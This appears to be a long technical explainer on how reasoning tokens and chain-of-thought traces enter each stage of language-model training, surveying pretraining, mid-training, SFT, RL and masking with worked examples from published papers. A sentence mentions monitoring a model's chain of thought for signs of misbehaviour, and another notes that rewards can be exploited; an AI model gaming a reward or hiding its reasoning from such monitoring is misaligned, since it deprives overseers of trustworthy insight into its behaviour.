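# Whether language models use reasoning tokens at every stage of training, and what undisclosed training means for interpreting their reasoning

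## What are reasoning tokens, and where in training can they appear?

Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads or writes between a question and its answer, as steps towards the answer. A model that has to work out 37 × 24 might first write that 37 × 20 is 740, that 37 × 4 is 148 and that the sum is 888, before answering 888. The space set aside for such steps is called a scratchpad. Steps written in ordinary language are called a chain of thought, and one complete recorded chain of thought is called a reasoning trace. Reasoning text can appear at every stage of training, but its role differs between stages, and a model trained on a lot of it does not necessarily rely on such text when it answers.

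The programmer Armin Ronacher, in *What Is Reasoning* (2026), describes reasoning as ordinary text between special marker tokens, which software uses to separate it from the answer. Training teaches the model to put its reasoning there, but it can also appear elsewhere. Ronacher reports older models that, with thinking switched off, reasoned inside a command-line tool and sent the text to a destination that discards it. Usage of "scratchpad" and "chain of thought" also varies. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves "scratchpad" for a workspace that holds results for later steps to reuse, and treats a chain of thought as a looser sequence.

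### Tokens, loss and reward

A token is a word, part of a word, digit or punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training on existing text compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The penalty at each position, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token: a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Over a whole text the loss is

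L = −Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to bring L down. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text as input.

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. *Why We Think* (2025), a review, estimates this at about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model with 32 billion parameters performs about 64 billion operations per token. If the model answers 37 × 24 immediately, it can use little more computation than that. If it first writes forty tokens of working, it repeats that computation forty more times, and each time it can use the tokens it has already written.

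Reward differs from loss in that it needs no correct text to copy. It is a score for something the model has written itself.

### The stages of training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear account of the order of training, because the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate versions of the models for every stage.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, teaches the model to predict the next token of text, in this case up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. Mid-training continues the same task on a smaller, selected mix, here 100 billion tokens with extra mathematics, code and question answering. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term "mid-training" reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it still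 has no standard definition. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, treat mid-training as a bridge to the later stages and say it strengthens mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long texts.

Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put reasoning traces into their mid-training mix, some written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In runs of equal length, adding both traces and instruction data raised the average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the traces from that of the instruction data. The base model is the result of this mid-training followed by further training on long documents.

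Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to imitate chosen example responses. SFT for the Olmo 3 reasoning models used about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning traces largely from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The Olmo 3 models then went through preference tuning, which uses pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse.

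In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as a matching answer or a passed test, it is called a verifiable reward. For the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and all later stages took about 9 of the 56 days of training.

Other pipelines skip or repeat stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two of them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from base model to RL. DeepSeek-R1 began with a cold start, which is SFT on reasoning traces just before RL, using a few thousand examples. It then went through RL, a second round of SFT and a second round of RL.

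### How models came to reason before answering, 2021–2025

The practice is older than the phrase "reasoning model". *Why We Think* traces it to work on algebra problems in 2017 and school mathematics in 2021. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced the scratchpad. Language models of the time were bad at long addition, partly, the researchers thought, because they had to produce the sum in one pass. The researchers changed the training text without changing the model's architecture. For 29 + 57, the new text showed the column-by-column working, including carries, between opening and closing markers, followed by the answer, 86.

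Nye and colleagues trained models on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad solved them, while models without one failed even at the largest size tested. The models without a scratchpad also failed completely on nine- and ten-digit sums, which were longer than any in training. A model fine-tuned to evaluate polynomials got 50.7% right with a scratchpad and 31.8% without one. In all these experiments, people or programs supplied the steps used for training. Nye and colleagues suggested that RL could remove the need for supplied steps by rewarding correct answers and reducing the reward as the model uses more scratchpad tokens.

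In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write out reasoning steps without further training. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, and large models followed the pattern on new problems. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more improved; smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with ordinary prompting. The ability must have come from the models' earlier training, but the experiment doesn't show which part.

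RL came into large-scale use with o1, which OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes as a model trained by RL to use its chain of thought before answering. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison saw it as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompts people had been using since 2022. DeepSeek published its recipe in January 2025. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* observes that essentially every major developer released a reasoning variant after that. By the end of the year, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RL from verifiable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

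### Why pretraining gives a model no scratchpad of its own

Ordinary pretraining gives a model no chance to stop at a hard passage and write out its reasoning. The training program already has the whole text, so at every position it feeds the model the true preceding tokens, whatever the model would have predicted. This is called teacher forcing. It is fast because, as *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) explains, it lets the program train on all positions in a single pass. A page of 1,000 tokens yields about 1,000 predictions at once. The prediction for position 500 is used only to compute the loss, because the model receives the true token for that position when it predicts position 501.

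The model does compute during that pass, since every position goes through the network's layers and later positions can use the internal results of earlier ones. But the number of layers is fixed, and the model doesn't produce text that it can read back. A few experimental methods are exceptions and make the model write thoughts during pretraining.

The model can still learn from reasoning already in the text. Suppose a web page shows the working for 37 × 24. When the model has to predict 888, the text already contains 740 and 148, so it only needs to add them. If the page gave only the result, the model would have to do the whole multiplication in one step. Using the working lowers the loss, so prediction alone can teach a model that steps lead to answers.

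In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a path-finding puzzle in which the first move requires looking ahead to the goal, while nearly every later move follows from the one before. Models trained with teacher forcing, which shows them the correct earlier moves, learned to predict the easy later moves from those but failed to learn the first. Similarly, a model may learn to continue someone's working more readily than to choose a good approach.

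Training also differs from later use. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) contrasts training, where each prediction is checked given a true prefix, with use, where the model continues from its own output and only the final token counts as the answer. Small errors then add up. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens exceeds 85%. Models normally train on continuations of their own writing during RL.

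### Five roles for a reasoning token

"The model was trained on reasoning" can therefore mean several things. A reasoning token can have any of five roles.

| Role | Who writes the text | What training does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A person, a program or another model | The loss covers it, so the model learns to predict it |
| Context | Anyone, including the model itself earlier on | The model reads it, but the loss skips it |
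| Sampled | The model in training | RL makes it more or less likely, depending on the reward for the attempt |
| Graded | The model in training | The reward function or reward model reads it and scores it |
| Discarded | A model that makes data or gives grades | Nothing directly; only the resulting answer, label or score goes further |

Some of these categories overlap. Graded tokens are also sampled tokens, and in pretraining every target also serves as context for the tokens after it. In the table, "context" means only text that never enters the loss, usually the question in SFT. For example, Bachmann and Nagarajan's formula for next-token training sums the log-probabilities of only the response tokens, conditioned on the prompt.

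Small design choices can determine whether reasoning is only sampled or also graded. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for a correct answer and, with equal weight, for keeping its reasoning between the right tags, but did not score the content of the reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language, and a safety reward model that scored the reasoning along with the answer. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary. Writing about o1, OpenAI argued that it could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought if it wanted to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour.

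Reasoning text is easiest to overlook when it is discarded. To build its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair of responses four times, then averaged the verdicts and discarded any reasoning the judge wrote before reaching them. Something similar probably happened with the Olmo 3 traces from o4-mini. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) notes that its hosted models do not provide their raw reasoning, while its downloadable gpt-oss models do. Any private reasoning o4-mini produced before writing a trace would therefore not have reached the training data.

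### One multiplication through every stage

In pretraining, the worked steps for 37 × 24 might come from a homework forum, and the model is trained to predict all of them. In mid-training, the model is still trained to predict the steps, but they may come from a trace that another model wrote for training, which includes a check of the result.

In SFT, the question is context, and the working and answer are targets. If the example asks the model to find the mistake in a pupil's working, the working is part of the prompt, so it is context. Preference tuning might pair a clear solution with a muddled one and train the model to favour the clear one.

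In RL, the model produces its own working. Suppose it attempts 37 × 24 sixteen times, the number of attempts DeepSeek used per question, and a checker gives 1 to attempts that end in 888 and 0 to the rest. If four are right, the group's mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. DeepSeek's method subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each correct attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. That number applies to the entire attempt, including the working. One of the four correct attempts might contain the errors 37 × 20 = 730 and 37 × 4 = 158. The errors cancel to give 888, so the faulty working is reinforced as much as sound working would be. When Wei and colleagues read the steps behind 50 correct answers from Google's LaMDA model, they found that two were correct by coincidence.

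The model's reasoning becomes graded text when the reward depends on it, for example through a bonus for staying in English or a judge model that scores each line. If the judge works through the multiplication itself before giving a score, its own reasoning is discarded text.

### Presence and dependence

These roles describe how reasoning tokens are present in training. Dependence is a property of the finished model. The model depends on its reasoning tokens if, for example, removing or altering its working would change its answer to 37 × 24.

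A model can be trained on reasoning tokens without writing them when it answers, or write them without special training. Olmo 3 Instruct comes from a base model that was trained on reasoning traces in mid-training, but its developers trained it to answer without writing any. Wei and colleagues' models had no special training for the task, but they did better when they wrote steps before the answer. When they wrote the steps after the answer, or wrote a row of dots instead, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary prompting.

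Nye and colleagues tried to separate the effect of training on written steps from the effect of writing them when answering. They took addition models trained with a scratchpad, trained them further to give the sum directly, and found no significant benefit left from the scratchpad training. Writing the steps while answering helped those models, but earlier training on the steps did little by itself. However, long addition nearly forces a model to write out its steps. A large model may well be able to compute 37 × 24 in a single pass and still write out the working. Later tests that cut short or corrupted models' reasoning found that how much the models relied on it varied considerably by task.

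## Are reasoning tokens used in pretraining?

Yes, pretraining uses reasoning tokens, mostly as text for the model to predict. Pretraining data has always contained reasoning written by people, and developers now add billions of tokens of reasoning written by other models. In a few experimental methods, the model also writes its own reasoning during pretraining, before it predicts the next piece of a document.

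### Worked solutions, synthetic traces and the open web

Textbooks, lecture notes, homework forums and commented code are full of worked solutions. People write these for readers, so they tend to leave out false starts and steps that seemed obvious. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a basic weakness of pretraining that the text rarely spells out the thinking behind it.

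Galactica, a scientific language model that Meta released in 2022, was an early example of training a model to use a marked scratchpad during pretraining. Meta included worked problems in the pretraining data and put special "work" markers around the steps. When a user added the opening marker to a prompt, the model would write out its working before answering.

Developers now also have models write solutions in bulk. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. With solutions in Python and conversational explanations of those solutions, this set came to 1.14 billion tokens. They also had a Qwen3 model rewrite mathematical web pages, which added another 5.6 billion. They list both sets as mathematics rather than "thinking" data, although both contain plenty of intermediate steps. Counts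 of reasoning tokens in pretraining therefore depend heavily on how a developer classifies such data.

Some model-written reasoning also enters pretraining data unintentionally. People post chatbot answers on forums, publish collections of traces and save model-written explanations in public code, all of which web crawlers can collect. Olmo 3's mid-training mix includes pages crawled from science and education sites between September 2024 and June 2025, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists three general web snapshots from 2025, when reasoning models were already public. DeepSeek has acknowledged that some web pages in its base model's pretraining data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Quality filters do little to stop this because they select clear, educational text, which includes good model-written solutions. A base model may therefore have been trained on reasoning traces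 even if its developer never added any.

### Traces in the Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 recipes

Nine of the sources in Olmo 3's mid-training mix are labeled "thinking". They supply about 8.3 billion of the mix's 100 billion tokens. That is only about 0.14% of all the tokens the model had been trained on by the end of mid-training.

About 1 billion of those tokens were new. For most of them, Ettinger and colleagues took existing mathematics and programming problems and added notes on difficulty, possible approaches, common pitfalls and ways to check the result. They had OpenAI models write traces for tasks built on these notes, such as inferring the original problem from an answer or debugging a program. A smaller set used problems that a Python program could generate and check, so the team could remove traces with wrong answers. The other 7.3 billion tokens were filtered or lightly rewritten versions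 of existing collections, including traces from QwQ and Gemini models.

The team tested the new data in short training runs of 5 billion tokens. In one comparison, a run on web text alone scored 18.4 on GSM8K and 7.9 on HumanEval, a programming test. Replacing part of the web text with the new traces raised these scores to 26.8 and 19.5. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 55.2 to 53.7. Some of the gain could have come from the subject matter, since the traces were about mathematics and code. But when the team compared the larger of the two new sets with a baseline already rich in mathematics and code, the traces still added about 14 points on a mathematics test and 14 to 20 points on programming tests. This is better evidence that the traces themselves help than the team's full-length comparison, which removed instruction data along with the traces.

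The team separated chat turns with plain line breaks in this stage and left the special tokens that mark turns for SFT. When instruction examples in mid-training included those tokens, the resulting base model printed them in its answers. Its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. A base model can therefore train on millions of long traces before it trains on a chat format.

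NVIDIA included reasoning traces in the pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Nano. It pretrained the model on 25 trillion tokens in two phases, the second using 1.5 trillion tokens of higher-quality data. One of the new datasets consists of science questions with full reasoning. To build it, NVIDIA selected advanced science documents from the web across a range of topics. A large Qwen3 reasoning model read a passage from each document and wrote a difficult graduate-level question that a reader could answer without the passage. In a separate step, the same model answered the question without seeing the passage. Each training example contains the question, the reasoning trace from answering it, and the answer, but not the model's reasoning from writing the question.

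This produced 4.3 million examples and about 31.7 billion tokens, or 0.13% of the total if Nemotron trained on each token once. NVIDIA also included SFT-style examples for code, mathematics and science, some with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Developers would once have saved such examples for after pretraining. The larger *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also had a 25-trillion-token corpus, and NVIDIA released synthetic pretraining data on algorithms, formal logic and economics alongside the model.

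### Can later training make up for a lack of early reasoning data?

If a model will see millions of traces in SFT anyway, it isn't obvious that it needs them earlier. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested this with four models of 8 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 1 trillion tokens. The baseline read only general web, mathematics and code text. For the other three, that text made up 80% of the mix and question-and-answer data with reasoning made up 20%. Each of the three had different reasoning data:

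- a large, diverse collection of 336 billion tokens, with uneven quality;
- a small, high-quality collection of 1.2 million examples with long traces;
- both collections combined.

All four models then went through SFT on the small, high-quality collection. The baseline and the model with the combined data also went through the same RL with verifiable rewards. The tests changed between stages and became harder after pretraining, so the average scores below are comparable within a column but not across a row.

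| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 52.7 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| None added, twice as much SFT | – | 34.0 | – |
| Small, high-quality | 55.0 | 37.3 | – |
| Large, diverse | 64.1 | 46.7 | – |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

Even with twice the SFT data, the baseline scored below the weakest of the models with early reasoning data (34.0 to 37.3). It was slightly ahead in science (40.7 to 40.0) but well behind in code (14.6 to 24.8). After RL, the gap between the baseline and the model with both collections was widest on competition mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school contest, the baseline got 12.3% right and the other model 45.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3.5 points.

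Akter and colleagues conclude that SFT cannot replace a foundation that pretraining failed to build. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it varied the amount of reasoning data along with the timing. The other models received 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining, a fifth of the 1 trillion total. Doubling the baseline's SFT data added only another 4.8 million examples. These would have to average about 42,000 tokens each to match, but the SFT runs handled at most 32,000 tokens at a time, so the baseline never received as much reasoning data as the other models. The experiment also only doubled the SFT data, so it can't show what ten times as much would do.

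Right after pretraining, the diverse collection helped far more than the small, high-quality one. But 1.2 million examples would have to average 167,000 tokens each to fill 200 billion tokens, so the model trained on the small collection must have read the same examples many times. Its weaker result could come from repetition as well as from narrow coverage. Adding the small collection to the large one made no difference at first, then gave 4.3 extra points after SFT. Akter and colleagues describe this as a latent benefit that SFT unlocks, but the SFT data was that same small collection, so extra practice on familiar examples might also explain the gain.

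Even so, the differences are large, and they persisted through both SFT and RL. Two models with identical SFT and RL ended up almost 19 points apart, which bears on the dispute over whether RL creates reasoning or only brings out what pretraining taught. The baseline's pretraining data also contained some reasoning, because its general corpus included ordinary mathematics and code.

### How much of the mix should be reasoning?

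When the number of pretraining tokens is fixed, adding reasoning traces leaves fewer tokens for other data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the balance between traces and single facts in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*. Suppose a model learns separately that Anna's manager is Ben and that Ben's landlord is Carla. A trace about Anna's manager's landlord teaches it to combine the two facts. If the traces never mention Ben's landlord, the model knows that fact but hasn't practiced using it in a chain of reasoning.

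The researchers built small artificial worlds of this kind. Every fact appeared on its own in the training data, but some never appeared in a trace. Each test chain required at least one of these missing facts. In these worlds, training on a mixture of single facts and traces could work better than training on either alone. The best share of single facts generally rose as the chains got longer and fell as more facts were missing from the traces.

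One might expect long chains to call for more traces. Huang and colleagues explain that a longer trace gives richer practice but also takes up more of the training budget, so broad coverage of the facts becomes more valuable. For a simplified linear model with a large number of entities, they derived the best weight for single facts:

β(z) = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L(1 − q)

and L is the number of steps in a chain. With four-step chains and half the facts missing from the traces, z is 2 and the best weight is about 0.58. With eight-step chains, z is 4 and the weight rises to 0.62. If three quarters of the facts are missing from four-step traces, z is 1 and the weight falls to 0.50. The formula always gives a value between one third and two thirds. It describes a very simple model after a fixed amount of training, so its direction is more useful than its exact numbers.

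Huang and colleagues then trained a 150-million-parameter version of Olmo 3 on 10 billion tokens of mathematics, varying the split between ordinary web text and worked solutions. They measured the loss per token on GSM8K solutions. The loss was 1.785 with web text alone, fell to a minimum of 1.608 with 20% worked solutions, was about the same at 50% as with web text alone, and rose to 7.513 at 100%. The collection of solutions held only 277 million tokens, so the 100% run repeated it about 36 times, and its high loss mostly reflects that repetition. The best share might be higher with a larger collection. Akter and colleagues also chose a 20% share, but they didn't test others.

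A final experiment varied when the solutions entered training while holding their total amount fixed. The loss was 1.744 when they were included from the beginning, 1.771 when they started after 40% of training, and 2.411 when they started after 80%. Starting later never lowered the loss, but the differences between early starts were tiny. A later start also concentrated the same solutions into a shorter period, so that in the run with the latest start, the final fifth of training contained nothing else. These runs measured loss in a very small model, without any SFT or RL afterwards, so they are only weak evidence for starting early.

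### Thoughts that another model adds to ordinary documents

Questions with worked answers are scarce compared with ordinary text, so some researchers add reasoning to ordinary documents. *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) asked an existing model to simulate an expert's thoughts while analysing each document, then added those thoughts to the end of the document. It trained a new model on the combined text with the usual next-token loss.

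They trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one with these thoughts and one without. Because the thoughts used up part of the 100 billion tokens, the model without them was trained on about three times as many documents.

| Test | Ordinary documents | Documents with thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.2 | 50.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.1 | 21.8 |
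| MMLU (general knowledge) | 26.2 | 46.7 |
| Average of five tests | 26.2 | 43.9 |

The difference persisted after identical SFT, with scores of 33.8 and 82.4 on 500 problems from MATH. Another comparison limited both models to the same 10 billion tokens of source documents and a training budget of 40 billion tokens. One model trained on the documents four times, while the other trained on them once with thoughts attached. The model trained without thoughts levelled off or improved slowly, and the other kept improving.

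Wang and colleagues suggest that thoughts make difficult tokens easier to learn. Their example is the answer 890 to a problem that requires polynomial division, the remainder theorem and a fact about divisors. But the thoughts come after the document, so the explanation is not yet in the model's context when it predicts 890 in the original text, and cannot help with that prediction. It can only help through what the model learns from predicting the thoughts. A simpler account is that the method is distillation on a huge scale, since the thoughts came from a model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. That would also explain why SFT on more R1 traces worked so well afterwards. The two accounts are compatible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

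Tan and colleagues instead placed thoughts inside the document. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b insert a thought wherever the text seemed to skip a step, leaving the original passages unchanged. They then trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to predict both the passages and the thoughts. Because a thought comes before the text it helps to explain, the model can learn to use the thought.

On five mathematics and science tests, the original model averaged 4.8%. Further training on 10.5 billion tokens of ordinary text raised this to 10.0%, and training on the same amount of text with thoughts raised it to 22.2%. The original model's score is suspiciously low. Tan and colleagues recorded 1.2% on GSM8K for Llama 3 8B, while Wang and colleagues measured 47.0% for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt included worked examples. Part of the gain may come from learning to write out a solution without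 such examples, rather than from getting better at mathematics.

### Thoughts the model writes itself

Training a model on documents with inserted thoughts teaches it to imitate another model's reasoning. The alternative is to let the model write its own thought in the middle of a document and reward it if the thought helps it predict the text that follows. No one has to collect questions for this, because the document's own text is used to check the thought.

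Quiet-STaR (Zelikman et al., 2024) was an early large-scale attempt to use reasoning tokens in pretraining. It continued the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model on web text. The model wrote several short thoughts at each position, and training reinforced those that made the next few tokens of the actual text more probable. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 5.9% to 10.9% without any training on questions and answers. The method required a lot of compute because the model wrote many extra tokens for every token of text.

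Reinforcement Pre-Training, by Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), uses a simpler reward. The model reads the start of a document, writes a chain of thought about what might come next, and then guesses. It receives a reward of 1 if the guess matches the true continuation and 0 if it doesn't. The model makes eight attempts at each position. Most tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, so the researchers used a small model to find the positions with the most uncertainty and trained only on those.

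The trained model predicted 23.8% of the hardest tokens correctly, compared with 20.4% for the starting model when it predicted them directly. After further RL, the trained model scored 58.3 on mathematics questions and the starting model scored 52.7. However, the experiment was quite different from ordinary pretraining. Dong and colleagues began with a 14-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length, because DeepSeek had distilled it from R1, and they used 4,428 competition problems with solutions as documents. The results show that next-token prediction can serve as an RL task for a model that already reasons well, but they leave open whether a fresh base model could learn to reason this way.

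Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, started from base models and replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one. (The letters stand for reinforcement learning pre-training.) Without a thought, the model's loss on the true next token is −log p(next token | context). With a thought in front, the loss is −log p(next token | context, thought). The reward is the amount of loss that the thought saves:

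r = log p(next token | context, thought) − log p(next token | context).

Suppose the text reads "37 × 24 =" and the next token is 888. If the model gives 888 a probability of 0.20 without a thought, the loss is 1.61. If a thought that works out 740 + 148 raises the probability to 0.50, the loss falls to 0.69, and the reward r is 1.61 − 0.69 = 0.92. A misleading thought that lowers the probability to 0.10 gets a reward of −0.69. The average of r over the possible next tokens, weighted by how often each occurs, is the reduction in expected loss. The reward therefore depends on how much a thought improves the prediction, and no judge checks whether the reasoning is sound.

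The current model computes the probability with the thought, and a slowly updated copy computes the probability without it. After each training step, the copy's parameters become a weighted average of their old values (99.9%) and the current model's values (0.1%). Hatamizadeh and colleagues say this setup stabilises training and makes the reward harder to exploit.

Like DeepSeek's method, the training program compares rewards within a group of attempts, which here are several thoughts for the same position. If the probability of 888 after each of four thoughts is 0.50, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, their rewards are 0.92, 0, 0 and −0.69, with a mean of 0.06. The program subtracts the mean and then, instead of dividing by the standard deviation, multiplies by 4/3 to correct for the size of the group. The results are about +1.15, −0.07, −0.07 and −1.00. The program leaves out the usual next-token loss,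 so the model learns only through the thoughts it writes.

The probability without a thought is the same for all four thoughts, so it cancels when the program subtracts the mean. If that probability were 0.60 instead of 0.20, all four thoughts would make the prediction worse, yet the update would be identical. The published update therefore teaches the model which of its thoughts work better than others, but doesn't directly teach it whether thinking first works better than predicting immediately.

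The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 1 billion tokens of general pretraining text. For comparison, the researchers continued pretraining another copy in the ordinary way on the same tokens. All versions then went through identical SFT and RL. The overall averages on mathematics and science tests were as follows.

| | Original base model | Continued pretraining | RLP |
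|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT and RL | 30.3 | 30.9 | 36.0 |
| After SFT and RL | 39.3 | 39.9 | 42.5 |

In these figures, RLP's advantage over continued pretraining halves after later training, from 5.2 points to 2.6, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that the gains compound. Nearly all of the early advantage was in science, where RLP raised the score from 34.5 to 39.7 and continued pretraining lowered it to 32.0. In mathematics, RLP reached 31.7 and continued pretraining 30.8.

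The same pattern appeared in a larger test on a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model. RLP raised the overall average from 42.8 to 61.3, but after SFT and RL the averages were 65.3 without RLP and 68.1 with it. On one of the two science averages, the model without RLP scored higher, 66.9 to 64.8. Much of the early gain from RLP would evidently have come from SFT and RL anyway.

Compute is the main obstacle to using such methods throughout pretraining. In principle, RLP can reward a thought before every token, but these experiments did so at only one random token per document, so the reward applied to far fewer than 1 billion tokens. Each chosen position needed up to 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each. Shorter thoughts worked much worse. The overall score was 11.5 with a 64-token limit, compared with 42.2 at 2,048 tokens and about 34 for the original base model.

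To check that the benefit didn't come simply from more computation, the team compared RLP with ordinary continued pretraining that used the same amount of computation, which let it cover 6 billion tokens to RLP's 170 million. RLP still scored higher, 43.4 to 38.0. RLP also outscored the team's own run of Reinforcement Pre-Training, 42.9 to 35.7, with computation matched in a similar way.

Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B first on inserted thoughts and then with thoughts it wrote itself. In the second step, the model read the start of a passage, wrote a thought and continued the text. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, compared the continuation with the real one and scored it 1 or 0, without scoring the thought. This RL step raised the average on the five tests from 22.2% to 33.9%. After a final round of RL on mathematics questions, the model reached about 38%, compared with 12% for the original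 model given only that final round. gpt-oss-120b had also inserted the thoughts used in the first step, so both steps relied on a much stronger model.

The same paper also describes a pretraining method that uses reasoning without showing it to the model being trained. A judge model compares several possible continuations of a document for quality, safety and accuracy, and the model being trained learns from the one the judge chooses. Tan and colleagues trained one version of this judge to write a chain of thought before its verdict.

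### Extra tokens without reasoning

All these methods give the model more computation as well as more words. In 2023, Goyal and colleagues tried adding only the computation. They inserted a meaningless "pause" token at random places in the pretraining text and later added a row of them after each question. The model could process these extra tokens before answering, but they contained no reasoning steps.

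A model with 1 billion parameters improved on eight of nine tasks when it was trained with pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning. When the pauses appeared only in fine-tuning, the gains were small or absent on most tasks. This may explain why the row of dots that Wei and colleagues tried in 2022 had no effect, since their models had never learned to use such filler. The gains from pauses also show that a benefit from extra tokens does not prove that the model is using their meaning.

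### What released models are known to use

Including reasoning in the training text is an established practice, but the published evidence suggests that having the model generate reasoning during pretraining is still a research method.

| Method | Who writes the reasoning | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions and traces in the data | People and other models | Released models, including Galactica, Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Nano |
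| Thoughts added to ordinary documents | Another model | Experiments by Wang and colleagues and Tan and colleagues |
| Thoughts written during training and rewarded for helping prediction | The model in training | Quiet-STaR, and experiments by Dong and colleagues, Hatamizadeh and colleagues and Tan and colleagues |
| Pause tokens | No one, since they have no content | Experiments by Goyal and colleagues |

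Researchers at companies that also train large models, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, ran these experiments, so the methods could move into products quickly. Outsiders usually can't check whether a closed model was trained with these methods. Developers of closed models rarely publish their pretraining data, and a base model's strong reasoning could come from any of the methods in the table.

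## How are reasoning traces used in supervised fine-tuning?

In SFT, developers usually train a model to reproduce whole reasoning traces, each followed by its answer. Some exclude the trace from the loss. Others use reasoning to produce good answers and then remove it from the training data, so that the model learns to answer directly.

### Learning a trace token by token

The SFT loss usually covers both the trace and the answer and weights every token equally. Mathematics examples in DeepSeek-R1's main SFT set average about 6,100 tokens, and the final answer may be only a handful of them. The loss doesn't distinguish necessary steps from habits of phrasing, so the rest of the tokens teach the model which steps to take, but also how often to double-check, when to write "wait" and how long to continue.

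*Learning to Reason* (Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly such habits carry over. The researchers collected 242,000 mathematics problems that both DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had solved correctly. R1's responses averaged about 15,500 tokens and those of gpt-oss about 3,500. They then trained two 12-billion-parameter base models on each set of responses.

After training on gpt-oss traces, the Mistral base model solved 88.8% of 500 problems from MATH, with an average response length of 3,456 tokens. After training on R1 traces, it solved 88.0%, with an average of 14,293 tokens. The other base model, from NVIDIA, showed the same pattern. A problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, so these scores can hide differences in reliability.

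Models can learn from incomplete reasoning traces. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (Hwang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) removed the middle of each trace, about 20% of all tokens, and trained on the beginning and end. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 75.2 on three tests, compared with 73.5 after training on full traces. The gain is small, and one of the tests has only 30 questions, so the safer conclusion is that removing the middle did no harm. But the average fell to 60.1 when the model was trained on traces that Claude Sonnet 4 had compressed while trying to keep the essential reasoning. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the compression disrupted the wording and structure of the reasoning. If they are right, style and content are hard to separate, even deliberately.

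### Leaving the trace out of the loss

Developers can exclude any part of an example from the loss by giving each token a weight mᵢ of 1 or 0:

L = −Σ mᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Giving tokens zero weight in the training loss is called masking. If the working for 37 × 24 has weight 0 and the answer has weight 1, the model still reads the working and learns to write 888 after it. It isn't directly trained to write the working, so when it is used, it has to rely on whatever way of reasoning it already had.

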